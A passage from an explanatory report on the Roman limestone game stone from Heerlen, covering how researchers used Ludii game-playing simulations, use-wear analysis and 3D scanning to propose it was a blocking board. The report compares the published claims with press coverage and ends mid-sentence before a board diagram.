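# The Roman game stone from Coriovallum and the use of AI to reconstruct its rules

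## What was claimed, and what a blocking game is

Ludus Coriovalli, Latin for "the game from Coriovallum", is the modern name of a board game that researchers reconstructed from a single stone. The stone is a block of white limestone about the size of a brick, number 04433 in the collection of Het Romeins Museum in Heerlen, a Dutch city on the site of Roman Coriovallum. Somebody cut a rectangle crossed by straight lines into its top, probably in the late Roman period. The pattern matches no known game. The surface is smoother along some of the lines, especially one diagonal.

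In *Ludus Coriovalli*, published online in the archaeology journal *Antiquity* on 11 February, Crist, Piette and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what sort of game would smooth the stone in that way. They had two software players compete 1,000 times under each of 130 configurations, each combining one set of rules with one reading of the lines, and counted how often pieces moved along each line. In nine configurations, pieces moved often along the worn diagonal and rarely where the stone shows little wear. All nine were blocking games, in which a player wins by leaving the opponent with no legal move. Crist and colleagues conclude that people most likely used the stone as a game board, and that a blocking game is a likely candidate for the game they played. If so, people in a Roman town played a type of game that historians had documented in Europe only from the Middle Ages onwards.

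Walter Crist, an archaeologist at Leiden University who specialises in ancient games, is the paper's first and corresponding author. Its co-authors include Dennis Soemers and Cameron Browne of Maastricht University, Éric Piette of UCLouvain in Belgium and Matthew Stephenson of Flinders University in Australia. Karen Jeneson is curator of the museum, and Luk van Goor, of the Heerlen restoration studio Restaura, made the 3D scans.

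Accounts differ on who led the work. In Flinders University's *AI sheds light on an ancient gaming mystery*, Maastricht and Leiden share the lead. In Leiden University's *Researchers crack the rules of unknown board game from the Roman period*, Crist enlists help from Heerlen and Maastricht, and heise online's *AI agents play Roman board game and thus determine its rules* accordingly places the lead at Leiden. In the paper's list of contributions, Crist led on the concept, method, analysis and writing, and Browne on funding and supervision. Crist's change of employer may explain part of the discrepancy. Crist was at Maastricht in 2023, as was the Digital Ludeme Project, the programme under Browne that paid for the research and built Ludii, the game-playing software used for the simulations.

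### Why the rules are missing

Nobody can look up the rules of a Roman board game. *The Ludii Games Database* (Crist, Stephenson and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to how games spread. People taught each other by explaining the rules or by playing, and most players could not write. Written rules became important only in the industrial era, when companies began selling games and wanted a fixed version. Until then, players agreed on the rules among themselves, so a game could change from one town or century to the next without anyone recording it. Crist told NPR that most people still learn checkers or tic-tac-toe from somebody who already plays (Larson, 2026, *How researchers learned the rules of an ancient Roman board game*).

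Little of the equipment survives either. *Fun in ruins* (Crist 2023) points to games that ethnographers have watched people play on lines drawn in the soil, with stones, shells, seeds or dried animal droppings for pieces. An archaeologist will probably never find such a board, and would have no reason to identify the seeds as gaming pieces. Most surviving boards were cut into stone, and even a well-preserved one shows only the places where pieces could stand and the lines between them.

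Ancient texts also mention games in passing. Historians can partly reconstruct ludus latrunculorum, the "game of little soldiers", from such remarks. Varro, writing about grammar, compares its board to a table of word endings, so the board was a grid. Ovid and Martial mention a piece caught between two enemy pieces. An anonymous poem in praise of a man named Piso describes players setting out their pieces on an empty board. Surviving boards have six to ten squares a side, and the sides are often unequal.

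Specialists still disagree about how the pieces moved. In the database paper, Crist and colleagues take Ovid to mean that the pieces moved in straight lines and could go backwards. Locus Ludi, a Swiss research project on ancient games, published a set of playable rules called *Ludus Latrunculorum* (2022). The project acknowledges that there is no information about the moves and says it chose ones that make for fluent play.

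Two other Roman games are reasonably familiar. Duodecim scripta, the "game of twelve points", was a dice game and a forerunner of backgammon; its track shrank over the centuries from 36 squares to 24. In three men's morris, also called merels, each player has three pieces and tries to get them in a row. The games scholar Ulrich Schädler writes in *Astragaloi* that it is the only Roman game to have survived antiquity unchanged, which is why its rules are secure although its Latin name is unknown. Schädler now thinks that a round version of merels probably never existed, although scholars long believed that the wheel patterns Romans scratched into their floors were boards for it.

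### Capture, race, alignment, blocking

The simplest way to sort these games is by how a player wins. In a capture game, such as latrunculi, players take enemy pieces off the board, in that case by trapping a piece between two of their own. In a race game, such as duodecim scripta, players move their pieces along a fixed track, usually by throwing dice, and the first to bring them home wins. In an alignment game, such as three men's morris, the first player to place pieces in a row wins. A blocking game usually has no captures, and a player loses when they have nowhere to move their pieces.

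Games can combine these elements. Locus Ludi's version of latrunculi also ends when one player cannot move, but the winner is whoever has captured more pieces. The catalogue in Ludii Portal's *Concept Search* breaks games down into 809 features, and lists captures, winning by a line and having no legal moves separately. A "blocking game" is one in which the sole aim is to immobilise the opponent.

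In most of the European examples the sides are unequal, and the larger side tries to trap the smaller one. Players seem to have thought of this as a hunt. Véronique Dasen, the archaeologist who led Locus Ludi, notes in Science News' *AI helps archaeologists solve a Roman gaming mystery* that the games' names in several languages liken them to hunting. In haretavl, the Scandinavian family from which Crist and colleagues took most of their candidate rules, dogs chase a hare.

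A board with five points is enough to show how a hunt of this kind ends. The points are the corners A, B, C and D of a square, and its centre E. Lines join E to every corner and run along every side except AD.

```
A         D
| \     / |
|    E    |
| /     \ |
B ------- C
```

The players take turns moving one piece along a line to the next empty point, and nobody may pass. Two dogs stand on B and C, the hare stands on E, and it is the hare's turn.

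The dogs occupy B and C, so the hare must go to A or D. Suppose it goes to A. Only two lines leave A, one to B and one to E, and a dog already stands on B. The other dog moves from C to E. The hare now has no move, so the dogs win, with all three pieces still on the board. If the dog on B had moved to E instead, the hare could have escaped through B. If the hare had gone to D at the start, the dog on B could have trapped it in the same way by moving to E.

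It also matters whose turn it is. If the dogs had to move first from the opening position, one of them would have to leave B or C. The hare could then move to that point, which has three exits, and two dogs can block only two of them. Crist and colleagues tested rules with either side moving first for this sort of reason. The example also suggests why a blocking game might wear a board unevenly. Two dogs can trap the hare only at A or D, so the important moves are likely to happen around those points.

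Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Hyvn ætter Hare* reproduces a Danish hare game from about 1860. The game has three hounds and ends in the same way, after which the players swap roles.

Several news reports used tic-tac-toe as an example, which was a poor choice because it is an alignment game. Scientific American's *Rules of mysterious ancient Roman board game decoded by AI* and Archaeology Magazine's *Archaeologists Use AI to Decipher How Romans Played Board Game* (2026) call it a blocking game, while Semafor's *Researchers use AI to decode ancient Roman board game* (2026) compares the Roman game to a more sophisticated tic-tac-toe. The database paper prints a description of tic-tac-toe in Ludii's own language, with one kind of move, adding a piece to an empty square, and one way to win, making a line of three. The confusion may have started because players do block each other's rows. But blocking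 a row only stops the opponent from winning with it. The opponent can still move, and a full board without a row is a draw.

Tic-tac-toe also could not explain the wear on the stone, because its marks never move and so could not rub the surface smooth. Three men's morris is more plausible, because players move their pieces once all six are down. Crist and colleagues therefore included three-in-a-row games among their candidates, but none matched the wear.

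### From a worn stone to a set of rules

The case for the reconstruction runs through four claims, each of which needs the ones before it:

1. The stone is a game board.
2. The wear on it comes from people sliding pieces along the lines.
3. Under certain rules, simulated pieces move most where the stone is most worn.
4. People at Coriovallum therefore played by those rules, or by similar ones.

In Antiquity's *AI simulation helps calculate the rules of an unknown Roman board game* (2026), Crist bases the first two claims on the stone's geometric pattern, its deliberate shaping, and the position of abrasion consistent with Roman gaming pieces. The paper includes other possible explanations. A mason may have been smoothing away old guidelines, someone may have used the block as a tool in an undocumented manufacturing process, or the wear may have gathered around the lines by accident after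 the stone went out of use. Jeneson is more definite in Maastricht University's *Thanks to AI, we can play a Roman game again*, saying that the team found no alternative explanation and that the stone really is a board game, but the paper's "most likely" is the safer wording.

The third claim rests on the match with the wear on the stone, which 121 of the 130 configurations failed to produce. The existence of a playable game is not evidence, because Ludii will always find rules for a line pattern like this one, as Soemers warns in the same Maastricht article. All nine configurations that matched were blocking games, but this is less impressive than it looks. Of the 130 configurations, 112 were variations on haretavl, which is itself a blocking game, so blocking games were always likely to dominate the matches.

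The fourth claim needs the words "or similar ones" because different rules can wear a stone in the same way. Crist and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the nine matches differ in details such as the number of pieces and who moves first, and that untested games might also fit. The evidence for a type of game is therefore better than the evidence for any exact set of rules.

Crist told *Antiquity* that the simulations were also meant to help confirm that the object was a board, on the reasoning that wear which fits a known kind of game probably came from a game. That inference is fair and adds some support, since random damage would not have to fit any of the candidates. But the same smooth patches are then used to identify the board, to select the rules, and to support the identification. If something other than play made them, there is no independent evidence to support the simulations,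 and no second stone with this pattern has been found to check the result against.

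## The stone: material, shape and findspot

Object 04433 measures 212 × 145 × 71 mm and weighs 3.38 kg. Somebody chiselled its sides into a rough oval and bevelled the edge slightly. Crist and colleagues found traces of working on every face. The maker took the most care over the top, which is smoother than the other faces and the only one with lines cut into it.

Readers can check the stone's shape in a downloadable 3D model, which Crist, Piette and colleagues (2024) released with the data and software from the simulations in *Ludus Coriovalli AI-Simulated Play*. Their description of the files gives the stone's object number as 04422, presumably a typing error, since the paper gives it as 04433.

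### Norroy limestone

The limestone comes from Norroy in north-eastern France, where the Romans had quarries near the Moselle between Metz and Nancy, roughly 200 km south of Heerlen. Builders in the northern provinces used it as a substitute for marble because it is white and soft enough to carve easily. *Roman bathing in Coriovallum* (Jeneson and Vos 2020), a study of the town's public baths, reports only one small piece of white Mediterranean marble from Heerlen. The town used Norroy limestone instead for its most prominent stonework, including the columns of the baths' main entrance, inscriptions and funerary monuments. A piece as small as object 04433 is unusual.

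According to the geologist Dreesen (2024), in *Aard en herkomst van de bouw- en decoratieve steensoorten uit de Romeinse*, the stone consists of rounded fossil fragments, mostly between 0.08 and 1.4 mm across. Each has a thin white rim, visible with a hand lens on a fresh break. The natural cement does not fill all the gaps between the fragments, so the stone is slightly porous. Its softness matters for the gaming theory because hard glass or stone pieces could plausibly wear it down.

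### The pattern

The maker drew the lines imprecisely, so any description makes them neater than they are. In its simplest form, the pattern is a rectangle with a straight line down the middle, from the top side to the bottom side. Two diagonals run from the upper end of this line, one to a point on the left side and one to a point on the right. Two more run from the lower end, one to a lower point on each side.

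```
+---------+---------+
|       / | \       |
|    /    |    \    |
+ /       |       \ +
|         |         |
+ \       |       / +
|    \    |    /    |
|       \ | /       |
+---------+---------+
```

The diagram shows which lines connect but is not to scale. On the stone the lines meet less neatly, and each end of the middle line may have three junctions close together where the diagram has one. This is probably why Scientific American described an oblong octagon inside a rectangle, while Leiden University described four diagonals and one straight line.

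Some lines also extend beyond the rectangle. Crist and colleagues suggest that these may be mistakes, which occur on other ancient boards too. They could not be sure, and arrived at six possible readings of the pattern as a playing surface.

Photographs can make the pattern look clearer than it is. The grey lines in the most widely published picture are pencil marks that somebody drew along the cuts before restorers cleaned the stone.

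### Findspot and the 1984 error

The museum's archives contain little information about the stone beyond its origin in Heerlen. Leiden University dates the discovery to the late 19th or early 20th century, and Crist gave Scientific American the same range.

Whether a find from those years was recorded depended on who picked it up. Jeneson and Vos explain that Heerlen had no municipal archaeology service until 1921. A year later the fast-growing mining town appointed Piet Peters, a former teacher, as archivist to record and collect every discovery. Many finds still went unrecorded. When an amateur archaeologist and a group of unemployed youngsters dug out most of the baths in 1940, they shovelled away the fill without noting which layer anything came from. The list from the excavations has 778 finds, and the museum no longer knows where 125 of them are.

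Several news outlets date the find most of a century too late. Popular Science's *Mystery stone is actually ancient Roman board game* and New Atlas' *Ancient Roman board game stumped experts for decades* both say that archaeologists excavated the stone in 1984. The mistake probably comes from Crist and colleagues' citation of Rieche (1984) for the earlier identification of the stone as a game board. Rieche's *Römische Kinder- und Gesellschaftsspiele* is an illustrated, 80-page book on Roman children's games and parlour games, which the Limesmuseum in Aalen, a German museum of the Roman frontier, published in its own series. The stone was already in a collection when this interpretation was published. Crist and colleagues credit Rieche with the idea but do not repeat any argument for it.

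Other reports add details that the archives do not support. According to DutchNews' *Stone is Roman gameboard and AI has worked out the rules* (2026), the stone was found near the Roman baths at the end of the 19th century, together with numerous gaming pieces of stone, glass and bone. Nobody identified the baths until Peters saw part of them on a building site in 1935, so "near the baths" must be a later description. The claim about the gaming pieces is harder to believe, because a set found with the stone would be the best evidence that it was a game board, and Crist and colleagues would hardly have left it out. They rely on pieces from Coriovallum in general, and Smithsonian magazine's *This Ancient Roman Game Board Was a Mystery* notes that the pieces in the museum's photograph did not come with the stone.

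The Flemish broadcaster VRT reported that the stone was found near a "Villa Coriovallum", in an article available in English as Nollet (2026), *How a Belgian researcher reconstructed a nearly 1.800-year-old Roman board game*. Coriovallum was a town, so this looks like a garbled version of "found at Coriovallum".

The archaeological context is missing. A coin or datable potsherd from the same layer could have narrowed the stone's date, and the type of building might have shown who was playing. Jacqueline Meier, an anthropologist at the University of North Florida who did not take part in the research, told Science News that knowing more about the context and the possible pieces would allow more interpretations of the board's place in social life.

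### How old is it?

People lived at Coriovallum for nearly five centuries, so "Roman" dates the stone only loosely. The town began under Augustus (27 BC–AD 14) at the crossing of two main roads, one leading from the North Sea to Cologne and the other north to Xanten. Its baths date from between AD 65 and 73. Around AD 100, builders enlarged the complex to four times its original area and added the entrance with Norroy columns.

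In the mid-third century, Frankish raiders crossed the Rhine, and towns along the main roads began to build fortifications. At Coriovallum, people dug a V-shaped ditch at least 6 m wide around the centre. The population probably fell sharply. Those who stayed rebuilt the baths rather shoddily with spolia, stone taken from older structures. They were still repairing a furnace after AD 390, and several pieces of spolia around it seem to have come from grave monuments.

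Crist and colleagues conclude from this rebuilding that the block was probably shaped and incised between about AD 250 and 476. Norroy limestone normally arrived as large architectural pieces, so a small block is probably a fragment recut from one of them. Recut architectural stone is typical of late Roman Coriovallum.

This is weak evidence for a date, because it shows only when recutting was common in the town. People also reused stone earlier. Jeneson and Vos date the main drain of the baths, which has a floor of Norroy slabs, to the enlargement around AD 100, and Dreesen identifies Norroy slabs in the drains as recycled. If both mean the same slabs, builders at Coriovallum were reusing this limestone 150 years before the late Roman period began. This is uncertain because workers altered the drain at least once afterwards. A small block also need not be recycled. Masons who trimmed a column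 on site would have left offcuts that anyone could have picked up.

A date after the Romans would do more damage to the paper's argument, because the claim to have found an unexpectedly early blocking game would fail. Jeneson and Vos think it likely that people carried off large quantities of building material from the baths after Roman rule ended, as they did at many Roman sites. Somebody in the Middle Ages could therefore have found a piece of Norroy limestone and cut a board into it, and nothing about the material rules this out.

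The dates in the press vary, probably because there is so little evidence for dating the stone. Éric Piette told VRT that it dates from roughly AD 200 to 400. Leiden University says it was worked 1,500 to 1,700 years ago, or about AD 325–525, which extends past the end of the paper's range. Maastricht University calls it nearly 2,000 years old. None of these accounts explains how its date was determined.

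### What else could it be?

Crist and colleagues considered whether the stone's shape and lines pointed to a use other than as a game board, starting with a brick. Builders at Coriovallum used Kunrade limestone from a quarry less than 5 km away. They left foundation blocks rough and smoothed facing blocks only on the visible side, whereas object 04433 has worked surfaces all round. An oval block with a bevelled edge would also be an odd thing to build into a wall. The choice of material is weaker evidence against a brick, because Norroy slabs were also found on the floor of a drain.

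The lines could also be an architectural drawing. Roman examples include a drawing that builders made on a pavement at Baalbek in Lebanon and the Forma Urbis Romae, a plan of Rome carved in marble. Both are far larger than the Heerlen stone, and nobody has recognised a building in its lines. The stone is unlikely to be a fragment of a bigger pavement drawing, because its bevelled edge would have separated its lines from those on the next stone and because Norroy limestone was not a usual paving material.

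The lines could more plausibly be stonecutters' guide lines, since masons did scratch marks into stone before cutting it. Crist and colleagues object that surviving guide lines can be accurate to the millimetre, and these are not. They also argue that masons expected guide lines to be hidden in the finished building, but someone smoothed the top of this stone and apparently wanted the lines to show. The second objection fails if a mason was smoothing away old guide lines, which Crist and colleagues do not rule out.

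The last candidate is opus sectile, a kind of inlay made from shaped pieces of coloured stone. Craftsmen occasionally used Norroy limestone for it, so the lines might mark out tiles that were never cut. But at 71 mm, the block is much too thick. A workshop at Caesarea Maritima, on the coast of modern Israel, and a depiction of the craft from the Baths of Diocletian both indicate that workers sawed the stone into thin sheets before shaping the tiles.

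These objections are mostly sound, and the one about opus sectile is close to decisive. However, they cover only a few possible uses, nearly all of them in building. Karen Jeneson told Maastricht University that the team had also considered whether the stone was a decorative architectural feature, but the paper does not discuss ornament separately. It also does not consider whether the stone was a practice piece, which crooked lines would not rule out. Crist and colleagues accept that shape and pattern alone cannot identify the stone's function, so they examined the wear.

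Some of the lines end very close to the stone's edge, especially at the corners of the rectangle and where they continue beyond it. This counts against its use as a game board, since pieces might seem likely to fall off. Crist and colleagues answered this objection by testing Roman gaming pieces, which do rest on the surface at those points. The largest pieces from Coriovallum are only 20 mm across. The researchers add that the edge would matter even less if the stone had been set into a larger object, such as a table. Jeneson likes this idea, and suggested to DutchNews that the thick, neatly finished block may once have been part of a table at an inn. No trace of a table survives.

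The cramped corners raise doubt about the paper's claim that somebody shaped the stone to display the lines. An oval is an inconvenient shape for a rectangular pattern, and a maker who could choose the shape would probably have left the block square. Perhaps somebody made the oval for another purpose and a later owner added the lines. In that case, a secure date for the shaping of the stone would not date the game.

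## The wear on the surface

When Walter Crist first saw the stone in 2020, the museum was already calling it a game. Crist did not recognise the pattern and had doubts. He told Larson that he then looked at the stone from just the right angle and noticed wear along the lines.

Light that falls almost level across a surface shows small bumps and hollows that light from above hides. Without equipment, Crist could see a smooth zone along one diagonal line, at the bottom right in the paper's pictures. Crist and colleagues measured the zone's inner edge, the one nearer the middle of the stone, and found that it runs parallel to the line, 16 to 18 mm away. They could not make out an outer edge.

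### How use-wear analysis works

Use-wear analysis is the study of how contact between objects damages their surfaces. Archaeologists use it mostly to work out what people did with stone tools. Pounding crushes the grains of a stone and leaves pits. Rubbing with something hard wears the high points flat, which is called levelling. Hard grit dragged across a surface leaves striations, fine parallel scratches that show the direction of movement. Long contact with something soft, such as skin or hide, can give the high points a micropolish, a shine visible only under magnification.

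An analyst also needs surfaces for comparison. An unused part of the same stone shows the effects of age and burial, which could otherwise be mistaken for signs of use. A replica that the analyst has worn down in a known way shows what marks a particular activity leaves. Without a replica, the analyst may be able to tell that something rubbed the stone but not what it was.

According to Crist and colleagues, researchers had suggested before that play leaves wear on game boards, but nobody had explored the idea systematically. They cite a 1990 article on mehen, an Egyptian game played on a board shaped like a coiled snake, and Crist's 2021 chapter on Bronze Age gaming stones from Cyprus. There was therefore no established description of a worn game board to compare with the Heerlen stone.

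### The depth map

Luk van Goor made the 3D model of the stone by combining two techniques, photogrammetry and photometric stereo. Both start from ordinary photographs.

In photogrammetry the camera moves. It develops the idea of stereoscopy, which since 1838 has used two slightly offset pictures to give an impression of depth, as *A more detailed explanation on the origin and further processing* puts it in describing the 3D model of a megalithic grave in Westphalia. The photographer takes many overlapping pictures from different positions, and software looks for the same speck of stone in several of them. A nearby speck shifts more between two pictures than a distant one. In the simplest case, with two cameras side by side, the distance to the speck is

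$$Z = \frac{f\,b}{d},$$

where *b* is the distance between the cameras, *f* is the focal length of the lens and *d* is how far the speck shifts in the image. Repeating this for a very large number of specks gives the shape of the whole object. Very shallow relief is harder to capture, because a height difference of a fraction of a millimetre barely changes the shift.

In photometric stereo the camera stays still and the light moves. A patch of matte stone looks brightest when it faces the lamp and darker as it tilts away. Its brightness is roughly

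$$I = \rho\,(\mathbf{n} \cdot \mathbf{l}),$$

where **l** is the direction of the lamp, **n** is the direction the patch faces and *ρ* is how pale the stone is at that point. The software knows *I* and **l** and has to find *ρ* and **n**. Three pictures with the lamp in suitably different places are enough to do so, and extra pictures reduce the error. The result is the slope of the surface at every pixel, and adding up the slopes from one pixel to the next gives the heights.

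Small errors add up, so photometric stereo can reconstruct a flat surface as a gently curved one. However, it captures fine texture very well, and photogrammetry captures overall shape well, so people combine them. Photometric stereo also separates how pale a surface is from how it slopes, which is useful on this stone because somebody had gone over its lines in pencil.

A depth map is a picture of the model in which colour shows height. The paper's two versions are easy to misread when viewed together because they use similar colours for opposite things. Pink marks the low areas along the lines in one, while reddish tones mark the high areas in the other, which is laid over a photograph of the stone.

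The map shows that the top is generally lower around the lines. It also shows more smooth zones, which Crist and colleagues could not see with the naked eye. The wear therefore extends beyond one diagonal, but it is very uneven. The centre line, for example, has very little.

Crist told Leiden University that some of the traces are a fraction of a millimetre deeper than others, meaning that they saw heavier use. In Maastricht University's version, the lines themselves are deeper, which would be much poorer evidence. The depth of a cut line depends mainly on how hard its maker pressed. A gaming piece is also much wider than the line, so it would slide over the groove without touching the bottom. If anything, it would wear down the surface on either side and leave the groove shallower. The useful measurement is the height of the surface beside the lines, which the paper describes.

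That height depends on more than the number of moves. Abrasion generally increases with both pressure and sliding distance, so a few heavy-handed players could leave as much wear as many light-handed ones. Nobody knows the original height of the surface. The maker may have bruised the soft limestone while cutting the lines, leaving it slightly low there before anyone used it.

Archaeologists are still working on this problem for much larger surfaces. Leiden University's *Testimony of Stones* project (2025–2026), whose partners include a rock mechanics laboratory, is studying whether the abrasion on ancient paving and thresholds can show how much traffic passed over them.

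### Under the microscope

The depth map shows where the surface is low, but a low area could come from wear or from uneven carving. Crist therefore looked at the grains under a microscope, on different parts of the stone and on two other pieces of Norroy limestone.

| Surface | Appearance of the grains |
|---|---|
| Smooth zone along the diagonal | Levelled and smooth, with no micropolish or striations |
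| Other smooth zones on the depth map | The same, but less marked |
| Rest of the top | Uneven surface, rounded grains |
| Underside | Much like the rest of the top |
| Face of a Roman inscription | Similar: uneven surface, rounded grains |
| Fresh break | Grains harder to tell apart |

The underside is the best of these comparisons because it is the same age as the top and spent the same time in the ground. Its grains are not level, so whatever smoothed the zones on the top did not smooth the whole stone.

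The inscription, number 3803 in the museum, extends the comparison to another object from the same town. Minis and Schorn (2019), in *Lateinische Inschriften vom Thermengelände in Heerlen*, describe it as two fragments, probably from a building inscription of the first or early second century. The letters were about 11 cm high. One fragment carries the name Tiberius Claudius, who may be the emperor Claudius. Builders later reused both pieces, and excavators found them on the site of the baths in 1940. The inscription is in the same limestone, on a face that a Roman mason dressed flat. Despite its long and fairly rough history, the grains on that face are still rounded and uneven. That makes it less likely that age, weather or burial normally levels Norroy limestone, although one inscription is a small sample.

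Crist and colleagues conclude that the levelling is consistent with abrasion by something harder than the stone. This is well supported, but glass gaming pieces, stone gaming pieces, a mason's rubbing stone and sand are all harder than limestone. The comparison surfaces are all either broken or not known to have been rubbed, so they cannot show which of these caused the wear.

The stone has no striations parallel to the diagonal, which would show that something moved along it. This is a little surprising, since a hard piece pushed back and forth over a dusty board should drag some grit with it. The pieces may have been too smooth to scratch the stone, or the scratches too fine to survive in such soft stone. Either way, the grains do not show the direction of movement, so the case for sliding along the lines depends on where the worn zones are.

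### Would Roman gaming pieces fit?

Roman gaming pieces were typically glass or stone counters shaped like a disc or a low dome. Several come from Coriovallum, and the paper includes a photograph of eight glass ones. Crist and colleagues argue that such a piece is easiest to move by pushing it along the line, whereas a player would pick up a taller piece, such as a chess pawn.

It is reasonable but not certain to assume that players slid the pieces, because many people pick up flat pieces when they play draughts. Maastricht University says Roman pieces were also made of bone and earthenware, while the paper's argument about abrasion mainly concerns glass and stone. The pieces were far too wide to fit in the grooves, so they would have moved on top of the surface, although Science News describes a player placing them "in the grooves".

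To decide where wear from play should appear, Crist and colleagues used the largest gaming pieces from Coriovallum, which are 20 mm across. If players kept to the lines, they expected wear only within 20 mm of a line. The smooth zone along the diagonal fits this expectation, since it ends at 16 to 18 mm.

The limit is generous, however, because a 20 mm round piece centred on the line reaches only 10 mm to either side. It could rub the stone 16 to 18 mm from the line only if its centre were 6 to 8 mm off it. A piece that stayed centred would have to be 32 to 36 mm across to reach that far, well above the maximum for local pieces. Domed pieces would reach slightly less far if they touched the board over less than their full width.

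Careless play might explain the difference, since a piece moved off its line will wear a strip wider than itself. Players may also have kept their pieces towards the middle of the stone, away from the cramped corner. But careless play should produce wear that fades out gradually, and this zone has an edge clear enough to measure to within a couple of millimetres. Crist and colleagues describe the wear as consistent with pieces of the usual Roman size and do not discuss the difference in the main text.

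The 20 mm rule also excludes little of the stone. It allows a strip up to 40 mm wide along every line, and even the simplest version of the pattern has nine lines on a surface of 212 by 145 mm. The strips overlap and cover most of the pattern. Play would produce wear inside them, but much accidental wear would fall there too. The narrow band of wear that follows one diagonal is better evidence of play than wear that merely falls within 20 mm of a line.

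An experiment could settle much of this. Somebody could cut the same pattern into new pieces of Norroy limestone, slide glass and stone counters along the lines a few thousand times, and examine the surface under a microscope. This would show whether counters level the grains without scratching them, how wide a strip they wear, and how many games it takes to lower the surface by a fraction of a millimetre. Rubbing another piece with a mason's tools would show whether that wear looks different.

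The main text of the paper reports no such test. Crist told Larson that the team could have had people play thousands of rounds and tracked every move, but they used software instead. Software can count moves along a line, but it cannot show how a glass counter affects limestone.

### Other things that could have worn it

Grinding is one of the easier alternative explanations to dismiss, because it does not need lines and the wear on this stone follows them. Crist and colleagues infer that the lines meant something to whoever was rubbing the surface. Uneven wear alone would not point to a game, since the movements used to grind grain or pigment often wear a stone unevenly.

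Probably the strongest alternative to the game explanation is that the lines were a mason's guide lines. A mason smoothing them away would rub along them with a tool harder than the limestone, and giving up partway through could easily leave one diagonal smoother than the rest. A rubbing stone can be any width, so the 16 to 18 mm width of the wear would need no further explanation.

The idea that a mason was trying to rub out the lines also has weaknesses. Rubbing stones tend to be gritty, so the lack of striations is at least as hard to explain this way as it is with gaming pieces. Limestone this soft should also have been quick to rub down, yet all the lines remain. A mason who wanted a clean surface would more likely have rubbed down the whole top of such a small block than followed the lines one by one.

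Wear at the junctions might help show whether the marks came from play or from a mason. Game pieces stop and start where lines meet, so those points should be worn at least as much as the stretches between them. A mason would have no reason to work the junctions more than the rest of the lines. The paper's main text does not include this comparison.

The stone may also have been a tool for making things, with lines to show a worker where to hold an object while rubbing it against the surface. Crist and colleagues call this "purely speculative". It also seems impractical, because the wear came from something harder than the limestone, and rubbing a harder object against the stone would mostly have worn down the stone.

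Finally, the wear may be unrelated to the stone's original use. Soil movement could have worn the stone after burial, but it would have had to rub mainly along the lines and only on the top. Handling since the discovery could better explain the pattern, because people who believe an object is a game will touch it where the lines are. Somebody traced the lines in pencil, restorers later cleaned the stone, and the museum has posed it with Roman counters for photographs. None of this is likely to have removed much limestone, though the stone spent roughly a century in collections before Crist examined it.

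### "Most likely" or "really is"?

Crist and colleagues call play a plausible cause of the wear and say the stone is "most likely" a game board, which is about as far as the physical evidence goes. Something hard rubbed the stone, probably guided by the lines, but nobody has shown that gaming pieces leave this kind of wear.

The public statements are firmer. In the Flinders University release, Crist says that the pattern and the wear "point strongly to repeated play rather than another purpose". In the statement from Antiquity, the object is a "possible" game board at the start and "indeed" a Roman one by the end, although the only new evidence in between is the simulations.

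Jeneson makes the strongest claim, saying in the Maastricht University article that the stone "really is a board game". Her reasons were that there is no other explanation, that the reconstructed rules account for the wear, and that they resemble games from comparable periods. But the paper she co-authored leaves three alternatives open.

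## The candidate rules: games recorded in later centuries

To test whether play could have worn the stone unevenly, Crist and colleagues adapted the rules of small European games to fit it. People recorded these games much later, mostly in the 19th and 20th centuries.

### The Ludii Games Database

The rules came from the Ludii Games Database, a free online catalogue that covered 1,058 board games by 2024. Its compilers wanted something more reliable than the usual reference books. In the database paper, Crist and colleagues complain that popular websites still depend on H. J. R. Murray's outdated 1951 history of board games and on books by R. C. Bell that do not always cite their sources.

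The compilers link rules to pieces of evidence, such as a surviving board, a picture, a text or a report by someone who watched the game being played. Each piece must at least help show where or when the game was played. A game can have several rulesets, which the compilers sort by origin. A "described" ruleset comes from someone whose own culture played the game, and an "observed" one from an outsider such as an ethnographer. Separate categories cover rules that modern scholars or enthusiasts have proposed. A ruleset is "incomplete" if the account lacks something essential, such as how to win.

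The evidence for some of these games is thin. Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Haretavl (Horsens)* concerns a cross-shaped Danish board with 29 points, known from an unpublished 19th-century diagram with incomplete rules. The entry quotes a modern guess about where the pieces started, but the compilers sensibly kept it out of the rules field. Another Ludii Portal entry, for the Danish hare game hyvn ætter hare, gives the date 1860 but relies on a recollection that M. Kristiansen wrote down in 1933, more than 70 years later. Both entries have a confidence score of 100, so the score evidently does not measure how complete or contemporary a description is.

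Crist and colleagues searched the database for games with 20 or fewer playing sites (the points where a piece can stand) and kept those from Europe. The relevant results were essentially three-in-a-row games and blocking games. Because blocking games are rare in Europe, the researchers added some played on larger boards.

### Writing a game in ludemes

Ludii stores a game as a structure of ludemes, a word that Pierre Berloquin coined in 1970. The database team uses it for any element of a game that one person can pass on to another and that affects play when changed. The number of dogs in a hunt game is a ludeme by this definition, but their colour is not.

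*Ludii* (Piette, Soemers and colleagues, 2019) defines a game as a combination of players, equipment and rules. The board is a graph, which is a set of points and the links between them. If pieces can move along any line, the links alone determine where they can go. A rule against moving backwards also needs directions, which Ludii computes from the layout of the board. Either way, a researcher can keep the rules of a hunt game and change the board, as the Heerlen experiment required.

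The five-point hunt from the start of this report would look roughly like this, with points A to E numbered 0 to 4:

```
(game "Five-Point Hunt"
  (players 2)
  (equipment {
    (board (graph
        vertices:{{0 2} {0 0} {2 0} {2 2} {1 1}}
        edges:{{0 1} {1 2} {2 3}
               {0 4} {1 4} {2 4} {3 4}})
      use:Vertex)
    (piece "Dog"  P2 (move Step (to if:(is Empty (to)))))
    (piece "Hare" P1 (move Step (to if:(is Empty (to)))))
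  })
  (rules
    (start {(place "Hare1" 4) (place "Dog2" {1 2})})
    (play (forEach Piece))
    (end (if (no Moves P1) (result P2 Win)))
  )
)
```

The `vertices` are the positions of the five points, and each pair under `edges` is a line between two of them. Both kinds of piece can step to an empty neighbouring point. The dogs in Adugo, a jaguar hunt, have the same instruction in a copy of Ludii's game files on Hugging Face. The hare belongs to player 1, who always moves first in Ludii.

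The `end` line makes this a blocking game. Piette and colleagues explain that a player in Ludii who has no legal move passes by default. Without that line, the game would continue even after the dogs trapped the hare.

Game descriptions in Ludii are short. Wolf and Sheep, a blocking game played on a draughts board, takes 55 words and symbols, compared with 794 in an older language that researchers used for the same purpose.

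### The rules of haretavl

The standard histories of board games overlook haretavl, a game in which three pieces try to catch one. Murray's book does not mention any game of this kind. Peter Michaelsen, a Danish parish priest, found the name in a dictionary of Jutland dialects while researching another game. In *Haretavl* (2009), he reconstructed the rules from dialect archives, children's books and local memoirs.

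The game had no standard board. The most widespread version has 11 points, and Michaelsen found it in Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Latvia and France:

```
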